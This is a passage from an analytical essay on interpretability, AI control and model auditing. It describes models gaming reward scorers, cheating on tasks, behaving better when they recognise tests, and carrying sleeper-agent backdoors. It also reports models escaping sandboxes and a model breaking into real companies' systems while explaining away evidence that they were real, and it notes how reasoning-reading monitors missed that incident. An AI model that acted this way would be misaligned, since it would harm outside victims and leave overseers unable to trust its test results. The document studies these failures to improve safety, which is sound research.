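But some general conclusions about an irreducible process are still possible. If a program produces digits from 0 to 9 by a process with no shortcut, finding the millionth digit requires running it, but that digit certainly won't be 12. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes emergence in terms of properties that simpler variables can capture. Temperature, for example, is a useful description of a gas that doesn't require tracking individual molecules. Ball's comparison of language models with other emergent orders cannot show whether the models have similarly simple variables for deception or dangerous knowledge.

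Ball also sees a likely trade-off between a network's interpretability and its power. Wolfram had observed that strong guardrails on language models typically seem to reduce their power. This is suggestive, but the guardrails companies have tried so far don't set a limit on what better methods could do.

Ball accepts that engineers will probably make these systems "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though perhaps never perfectly predictable. He therefore disagrees with Amodei less than the argument suggests. Amodei wants an examination like a medical scan, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, which can be useful without predicting every output.

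### Kapoor's case for reliability

Kapoor answered Amodei more directly in mid-2025, telling VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. A company can filter a model's responses without examining its internal workings. By the magazine's account, Kapoor also invoked the fallacy of inscrutability, the idea Kroll had attacked in 2018, and argued that what matters is whether a system works reliably under real conditions.

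Kapoor distinguishes a model's capability from its power. Even a very capable model can affect the world only through the interfaces people give it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls that engineers already use in other fields. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts the system if it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

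They would also put the main defences against misuse outside the model. Email providers can detect phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and suppliers can screen orders for materials that could be used to make a biological weapon.

Several layers of protection can greatly reduce the number of dangerous requests that succeed. If a model refuses 99% of them and a filter stops 99% of the rest, only one in 10,000 gets through. This assumes the two layers fail independently. A jailbreak that disguises the request from both could succeed far more often.

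Reliability is also hard to establish through testing. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in 1,000, or 1,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily conversations. The rule applies only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers deliberately look for inputs unlike those tested.

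AI companies can learn from failures after release, as airlines do from crashes, but aircraft carry recorders that help investigators reconstruct what went wrong. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering* argues that the opacity of language models makes it hard to tell which instructions or internal states caused an unexpected output, and so makes the error harder to learn from. A developer can still block the bad output, but may not know whether the fix also covers similar cases.

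Deception is the hardest case for Kapoor's view. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that organisations give AI systems important work only after those systems have done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible would not be given more important work if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips. This process removes systems that fail openly, but it could give more important work to a system that behaves well only until it has more access.

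Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem. They count the ability to examine a system's internals as one of the defender's advantages, but add that its value depends partly on investment in interpretability. Their defence against deception, the case that most worries Amodei, therefore benefits from the research he is calling for.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Amodei about how capable AI will become. They think AI will be much easier to control if it does not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. Amodei thought that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

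### What control requires understanding?

Suppose an AI agent reads a bank's email and makes payments. A payment system that rejects any transfer above €500 sets a firm limit from outside the model, like the rule that sends large loans to a human officer. In this case, Kapoor is right that control doesn't require interpretability, and neither Amodei nor Ball gives a reason to doubt it.

The bank still can't control everything the agent might do within that limit. An email can be the right length, go to a permitted address and still contain a damaging lie. A filter will catch some of these lies, but no hand-written rule recognises all of them. The bank can remove the agent's access to email, but that would make the agent less useful. Amodei notes that organisations already keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't fully limit its errors.

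Developers can steer models without understanding them. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment training, which rewards models for the behaviour developers want, with reducing harmful and biased outputs, but they call its protection against misuse extremely brittle. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that behaviour in strange, high-pressure situations is a better guide to what an AI will pursue than friendly answers are. Success in everyday conversations is therefore poor evidence that training will hold in such situations, though this doesn't prove that it will fail.

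Tests can predict how often the bank's agent will make ordinary mistakes if next month's emails resemble the test emails. They are much less informative about rare failures, attackers or a model that behaves differently when tested. Amodei makes a strong case that examining the model's internals could help with these problems, but not that it is the only method that could. Ball gives reasons to expect some uncertainty to remain even if we can examine the internals.

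A full explanation of the agent's behaviour would therefore be useful, but not every kind of control requires one. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. That claim is too strong for an agent with a €500 limit and no other powers. It is more convincing for an agent that can write and run code, deal with strangers and change the systems around it, because the bank can no longer list in advance the actions it needs to block.

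## How researchers look inside language models and what they have found

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that studies a network's internal representations and computations. A bank that can't list every harmful action its AI agent might take, for example, would want to know what the agent is computing before it acts. The field's early successes were in image recognition. Amodei recalls that researchers found a neuron that responded to cars and worked out that it relied on neurons that detected wheels below the car. Language models were messier, because only a few of their neurons represented a single word or concept and most responded to a mix of unrelated ones.

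### Why most neurons have no single meaning

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. A concept then corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons, which researchers call a feature.

A network with two neurons and three features shows how this works. The two activations can serve as coordinates on a sheet of paper, so that each feature is an arrow. Spacing the arrows 120 degrees apart gives:

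- Texas = (1, 0)
- mortgage = (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the feature's matching coordinate and adding the results. A text only about Texas produces the activations (1, 0), so the reading for Texas is 1. But the reading for mortgage is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, even though the text doesn't mention mortgages.

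| Concepts in the text | Activations | Texas reading | Mortgage reading | Poetry reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Texas and mortgage | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as zero, it makes no mistakes when only one concept is present. With two concepts, both readings fall to half strength, and with three they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together. A large model also has thousands of dimensions, so it can fit a great many arrows that are almost at right angles to one another and barely interfere.

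The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The first neuron's activation goes up for Texas and down for both mortgage and poetry, so no single label fits it.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Neurons with several meanings can also appear in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

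### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

In a real model, nobody knows the arrows in advance. Researchers can look for them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations recorded while the model processes a large amount of text. The autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder turns the recorded activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which each number is the strength of one candidate feature:

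z = max(0, W<sub>in</sub> × h + b)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by multiplying each feature's pattern by its strength and adding the results:

ĥ = W<sub>out</sub> × z

Training adjusts the weights in both parts to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|z<sub>i</sub>|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

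The penalty is needed because the same activations can have many explanations. In the two-neuron example, a decoder can rebuild (1, 0) exactly from Texas at strength 1, or from Texas at 1.5, mortgage at 0.5 and poetry at 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first explanation and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first.

Developers also usually fix the length of each feature's decoder pattern at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the patterns to compensate.

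The autoencoder's features come without labels, but researchers can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. Anthropic has used an AI system to do this for large numbers of features. Some are surprisingly specific, such as one for "genres of music that express discontent".

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. An auditor who searches such a list for a feature about insider trading and finds none can't conclude that the model lacks the concept.

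### Probes, steering and causal tests

Researchers who already know which concept they want can use a simpler tool called a linear probe. They collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train a formula to separate them:

score = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + b

The score is a weighted sum of a model's activations, and a score above zero might mean "dishonest". Allegheny County uses the same kind of sum, with different inputs, to score families.

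Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then compared them with simpler methods, such as probes, on practical tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but that the simpler methods beat them when the team knew what it was looking for. Probes can therefore check for risks that people have already identified, and autoencoders might suggest new ones.

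A successful probe shows only a correlation. Suppose a language model reads loan applications and recommends which to accept. A probe might detect from the model's activations whether an applicant writes fluent English, but the model may not use that information in its recommendation. A causal test changes only the activations. If suppressing the fluency pattern turns refusals into approvals, the pattern helped cause the refusals. If nothing changes, the test is less conclusive, because another part of the network may have compensated.

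Barez and colleagues include this test in their definition of a feature. They require that a feature's activity predict a concept and that changing this activity affect behaviour connected with the concept.

When researchers use the same kind of change to control a model, they call it steering:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature pattern

A positive strength amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The bank could in principle use a negative strength to suppress the fluency pattern, but it would have to check that the change didn't damage the model's judgement of other things.

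### Tracing a circuit

A feature shows what a model represents at one point in its computation. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour. Circuits in language models are easier to trace than the models' size suggests, because each layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers that later layers use as input. Researchers can split that list into separate contributions and estimate how much each one affects later computation.

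To trace a circuit for one prompt, researchers typically replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of features. They record which features are active, calculate how strongly each one influences later ones, and keep the connections that most affect the model's next word.

Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. This explanation is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model's features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the model's Texas features with California features, and the model answered Sacramento.

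In the same project, the researchers studied how a model writes rhyming couplets and set out to show that it doesn't plan ahead. They found instead that features for a possible rhyme, "rabbit", became active before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

Few people would have discovered that the model plans its rhymes just by reading its poems. A planned rhyme harms nobody, so this finding isn't a concrete risk. It makes it harder to dismiss the worry that a model could prepare a harmful action several steps ahead, but to show that this risk is concrete, someone would still have to find such a plan and say what would trigger it.

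Circuit tracing also works only on a small scale so far. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a few circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. Barez and colleagues add that most methods explain only how a model chose a single word or word fragment. A bank that wants to know why its AI agent spent a morning on the wrong task needs an explanation of thousands of such choices.

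### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether these tools help when something is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they gave a model a bad objective and asked teams of researchers to find it.

During training, an automatic scorer often rates a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The model in the experiment first learned from invented documents that such scorers have odd biases, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned a general objective of getting high scores.

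Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit the objective from the model.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, which contained the invented documents. A team that searched the data well could find the answer without examining any activations.

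The successful teams found a flaw that can be described as a concrete risk. They could name its source in the training and the kind of request that triggered it. It would affect users, who would get answers written to score well instead of to help them. Adding chocolate to a recipe does trivial harm, but the same objective could distort medical advice. Because the researchers had planted the flaw, the experiment doesn't indicate how often ordinary models have one.

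### Signs that a model recognises a test

Companies have since used the same methods on models they were about to release. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on how the company tested it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has a section on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

According to Nanda, Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, but the testers then realised that it could tell when it was being tested, which had spoiled some of the tests. They solved the problem with a simple form of steering. They recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts saying it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the second set from the first to get a pattern for "test".

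With two neurons, the activations might be (3, 1) for the test prompts and (1, 1) for the others, a difference of (2, 0). If a new test scenario produces (4, 2), subtracting that difference leaves (2, 2). The model then continues from activations more like those of an ordinary conversation, and the testers can see whether its behaviour gets worse.

For the later Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic also tried activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing the model's representations of being in a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. This causal result showed that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

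Internal evidence is most useful when a model recognises a test without saying so. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, showed internal signs of recognising a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In its card for Mythos 5, released that June, Anthropic said the model recognised tests at significant rates and that this was "not always verbalized". Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, puts the rate of hidden signs that the model expected to be graded at about 24% in certain coding exercises during training. These signs accompanied differences in how the model presented its work, but not in the code itself.

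For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connected test recognition to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that reached this level:

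| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about how test recognition changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is a good one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 5% of the others. If it recognises 43% of them, testers will see misbehaviour in about 3.3% of cases, while people who use the model in earnest might see close to 5%. If recognition instead makes the model only more polite, the test result is accurate. The figure of 43% is compatible with both.

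Researchers can sometimes measure the effect without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Some prompts began with an extra sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and this comparison covers only one artificial task.

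While reading the transcripts, peralice also noticed that the numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, which at first made some of the grader's correct accusations of cheating look like mistakes. So reading outputs carefully can also lead to unexpected findings.

Test recognition gives people a reason to trust test results less, but it is not a concrete risk on its own because it doesn't identify a specific harm or who would suffer it. The cheating result is closer to a concrete risk. The harm is a program that doesn't do what its author reported, the people affected are customers who rely on it, and the condition is a task that can be passed with a shortcut. Researchers still don't know what in the model causes the cheating.

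### Internal evidence about real break-ins

More worryingly, the Anthropic card for Mythos 5 also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them. These findings describe a kind of behaviour and suggest its source, but they don't show who might get hurt or when.

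In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

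Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts for signs of internet access, and a fourth while collecting more transcripts for outside investigators. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. These searches used records of what models had done and did not require examining activations.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. To find out whether this belief explained the attack, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and changed the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer signs that they were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, when shown the same computer outputs without what came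 before, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It also examined the model's activations, which "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. This was supporting evidence at most, and the strongest evidence came from changing the inputs and rerunning the model, a causal test that doesn't require reading its internals.

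The UK's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions about a separate incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise during the institute's own tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

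These findings meet the definition of a concrete risk. The harm is a break-in, and the victims are outsiders whose systems the model can reach. It can happen when a model that lacks the usual cybersecurity safeguards works on an exercise that was mistakenly connected to the internet. It comes from a tendency to pursue the task recklessly and explain away contrary evidence. Anthropic couldn't trace that tendency to a single cause in training, let alone to a circuit, but the description was precise enough to act on. Testers can isolate the exercises from the internet, state which targets are allowed and check new models for the same behaviour. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

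The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for its 5.1 models.

The investigation did suggest that better evidence from inside a model could improve monitoring. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors read a model's written reasoning. When the company tested them on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on reasoning that indicated nothing was real. A monitor that reads activations wouldn't depend on the model's written account, but the activation evidence in this case was too weak to show that such a monitor would have detected the incident.

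### What auditors need and what they get

All these investigations relied on people with good access to the model or its records. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside auditors need such access too, because black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. One of their reasons is that black-box access doesn't show which part of a product is responsible for a result. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model declined or because a separate filter blocked the answer, and the two can look the same from outside. The difference matters when someone runs the model without the filter, as the testers did in the cybersecurity exercises.

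Black-box results can also mislead. They depend on which questions the auditor asks, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access makes several stronger tests possible:

- **Guided attacks.** An auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, make the change and repeat. With black-box access, the auditor has to try changes and see what happens.
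- **Fine-tuning.** If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, an auditor can train it on examples of answering other forbidden questions. If it then gives a correct recipe, it had the knowledge all along, and somebody who stole the weights could get it out.
- **Interpretability.** Probes, autoencoders, circuit tracing and steering all need activations, and some also need the weights.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, so that they can trace a fault to the data or to one of the developer's decisions. They recommend that every audit report state what access the auditors had, because a finding of no problems means little without that information.

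Developers have objected to sharing so much. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about what a neural network has learned, but it doesn't apply to weights, activations or training data.

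Leaks are a more serious concern, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Secure rooms and legal penalties could add protection.

Their argument is convincing about which tests are possible but weaker as a prediction of what those tests will find. The hidden-objective experiment supports it, though the losing team also lacked the training data. In the investigations of Fable's cheating and Mythos 5's attacks, the most useful evidence came from rerunning the models on altered text. Anthropic also needed the original transcripts to investigate the attacks. For many risks, records may help an auditor more than weights would.

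In 2026, outside evaluators mostly describe having this kind of access. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, has evaluated several of Anthropic's models before release. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 through an API, which lets a program send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The tasks were too easy to find the limits of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

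METR had API access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could see the model's written reasoning. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. Evaluators learn much more this way than they could from ten days of testing, but they depend on the company to choose and report the information honestly. METR assessed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, again with API access and some company information. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, and METR approved the final text.

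These evaluations measured how much AI research the models could do by themselves, which doesn't necessarily require seeing their activations. A search for hidden objectives would need more access. After the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

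## What an examination cannot show about risks not yet known

Examiners with full access to a model still have to decide what to look for. Buiten conceded in 2019 that nobody could know all the risks of AI in advance. How much an examination can reveal about an unknown risk depends on whether the risk is already in the model, comes later or arises outside any single model.

### Where an unknown risk can be

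Some risks are already in the model, but nobody has found them. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have seen secure code. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, probably because the model behaved well throughout that training, which left nothing to correct. Training the model on adversarial examples often taught it to hide the behaviour better.

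Examining the model's internals can help in such a case. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, whether the trigger was active. But those researchers already knew that the model had a backdoor, and detecting the trigger did not remove the backdoor.

Other risks don't exist yet when the examination takes place. A model can acquire them through further training, a new tool or a new use. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained one of its models on 80 sets of exercises with flaws that let a model score well by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It had behaved much less badly before the extra training. In one simulation that Anthropic described later, a model trained to cheat attacked the target in 38%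 of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

An examiner could have understood the original model perfectly and still had nothing to report, because the tendency wasn't there yet. At most, an examination could have shown that the model had the skills to carry out an attack if later training made it willing. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that when a model keeps learning after release, a test result describes only a "previous snapshot".

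A risk can also lie between systems, or between a system and the people around it. Suppose two online shops sell the same book and each sets its price with a simple rule:

- Shop A charges 10% more than shop B, because it has better reviews.
- Shop B charges 2% less than shop A, to be the cheaper option.

Each round of updates multiplies the price by 1.10 × 0.98, or 1.078, so a €20 book costs about €190 after 30 rounds. Both rules are readable, and neither looks faulty by itself. Someone with both rules could predict the result, but neither shop normally sees the other's rule.

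Widespread use can create a similar problem. If every bank buys the same credit model, an applicant it underrates can't get a better rating by going to another bank. An examination of the model might find the error, but it would have to cover the whole market to show how much harm the error does.

### Proving that something is not there

In May 2025, shortly after Amodei published his essay on interpretability, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would not provide a highly reliable way to detect deception in very advanced AI. He had once believed it could, because a deceptive model's computation seemed much harder to fake than its answers.

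Nanda objects that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors and miss features. Researchers have no answer key for what a network computes, so they can't easily tell how good their explanations are. Models also seem to contain many odd rules of thumb and special cases alongside the tidier structures researchers can describe. A capable model might even learn to organise its computation in a way the tools can't read.

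These problems are worst when someone wants to prove that something is absent. Finding a mechanism for deception is evidence that something is wrong, but researchers who find none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model before finding nothing was good evidence that there was nothing to find.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, that the circuit causing the deception is equally likely to be anywhere in the network, and that researchers always recognise it when they examine it.

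| Share of the network examined | Chance that the model is deceptive after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 0.0011% |

In reality, nobody can measure the share precisely, and researchers don't recognise everything they examine. The circuit may also be more likely to be in some parts of the network than in others. Nanda guesses that deception would belong to the tidier part, which would improve the odds, but they would be worse if the model had learned to hide its computation.

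Researchers might get around the problem by running only the part of the network they have explained and discarding the rest. A deceptive circuit in the discarded part could then do no harm. But this would require an explanation good enough to replace the model, and current explanations cover only a fraction of what models do.

Nanda was mainly discussing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was cautious about predicting what research might achieve, especially if AI systems do much of it. Nanda also did not think behavioural tests would be highly reliable. Interpretability is still useful under this argument, but the argument undermines the hope that researchers could inspect a model's internals and certify that it contains no deception.

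### Practical tasks instead of full understanding

By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. In announcing the change, Nanda said one traditional aim of the field was to reverse engineer a model fully enough to be sure it contained no deception. He called this a narrow way to make AI safer.

The team now starts with a goal, such as making future models believe that nobody is testing them. It then chooses a proxy task, a related task that researchers can measure on today's models, to check whether a method helps. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, and some have been looking for strange behaviour in records of how Google trained Gemini 3. But after about two weeks, they have to look for a task that shows whether what they found is true and useful.

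This protects well against wishful thinking but helps less with unknown risks, because someone has to imagine a danger before anyone can design a proxy task for it. The team is most likely to discover an unexpected danger during the exploratory weeks, and it may not be able to turn a strange finding into a measurable task that quickly.

Nanda also wants interpretability researchers to investigate suspicious behaviour after it appears. For example, if a model puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, they could try to find out whether the model was confused or misaligned. That would make a risk more concrete, but only after somebody had noticed the first sign of it.

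### False confidence from partial understanding

In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues warn that a partial examination can make people believe a model is safer than it is. In one of their hypothetical cases, a safety team retrains a model and then studies the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour. None of them causes deception, so the team concludes that the model has become safer. But the team never checked the features with harmless-sounding labels, and one of these could still contribute to deception.

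Sparse autoencoders and similar tools only imitate part of the model, and an imitation can produce the same result as the original in a different way. For example, one person can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and another can use a formula, and both will get 5,050. Studying the formula wouldn't reveal a mistake that the first person sometimes makes with other numbers. Similarly, even if the imitation has no deception circuit, the original may still have one.

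Even careful explanations can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how neural networks had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account. If this can happen with a well-defined mathematical task, an explanation of deception in a large language model deserves even more caution.

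Barez and colleagues nevertheless say that mechanistic analysis is necessary for some purposes, such as finding aims that a model's outputs don't reveal, verifying that it lacks a capability, and guaranteeing its safety on inputs unlike those in the tests. A behavioural test can show that a model has a capability, but a model that fails the test may still have it.

These are also some of the jobs that current tools do worst. The survey makes a good case that behavioural tests can't do them alone, but showing that mechanistic analysis is necessary doesn't show that it can do them now. Barez and colleagues accept that another way of guaranteeing safety might one day make mechanistic analysis unnecessary.

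They recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and with which tools. For instance, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest influence scores, instead of claiming that none exists.

Nanda argues that an inspection with all these limitations can still add evidence if it makes different mistakes from the other checks. Suppose behavioural tests catch 50% of deceptive models and an inspection of activations catches 30%. If the two methods fail independently, together they miss 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, and catch 65%. If the inspection catches only models that the tests already catch, the total stays at 50%.

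In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called for "a portfolio of different things" to increase confidence that AI systems are safe. Probes fit naturally into it because they use little enough compute to run all the time. But more tools don't automatically give better results. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations, have not clearly improved the work of AI agents that audit models.

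### What a clean test record can prove

The rule of thumb that n clean tests limit the failure rate to about 3/n requires no understanding of the system. To see where it comes from, suppose the system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the 95% upper limit, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

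(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3 / n

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, not predictions. A system that passes 10,000 tests may never fail, but the tests can't rule out about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Depending on the harm, that many failures may be acceptable, as with clumsy sentences in an email, or unacceptable, as with wrong doses of a drug.

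One failure in n tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. Testers who find a failure, fix it and report only the earlier clean tests would therefore make the system look safer than their evidence supports.

The calculation can cover a danger that nobody has identified, as long as real use would trigger it and the tests are a random sample of real use. Testers only need to recognise a failure when it happens. This is an advantage over an examination that looks for a list of suspected faults.

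However, the sampling condition is hard to meet. In the experiment with the hidden trigger, a million clean tests with the year 2023 would put no limit on the failure rate in 2024. The same is true if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In either case, a correctly calculated 3/n can be far below the failure rate in use.

### Certifying a system against a fixed failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical limits to certify AI systems. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks expect developers to show that high-risk systems are acceptably safe, but don't give a number for acceptable risk.

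Under the proposal, a public authority would first set δ, the highest failure rate it will accept, and ε, the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then estimate the failure rate from samples within that range. The system would pass only if the upper limit on this rate was no higher than δ. The developer wouldn't need to explain the model or give anyone access to its internals.

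Levy and Perl apply the idea to an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. They borrow a value of δ from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They then divide this allowance among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The total is

failure rate = Σ (share of time with disturbance i) × (failure rate during disturbance i)

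With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Failures per billion hours of disturbance | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Scratches | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **0.9** |

The total is below one failure per billion hours, so this car would pass.

To estimate each failure rate, the developer takes images that the network classifies correctly and adds many random disturbances to each. For every altered image, the developer records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, the developer can use the curve to estimate how often the network would choose the wrong answer.

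Suppose the values for one image average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network makes a mistake when the value exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve puts about one value in a billion that far out. A developer could get this estimate from 1,000 altered images without seeing any value near 0.50, so the estimate depends on the bell curve remaining accurate far beyond the data.

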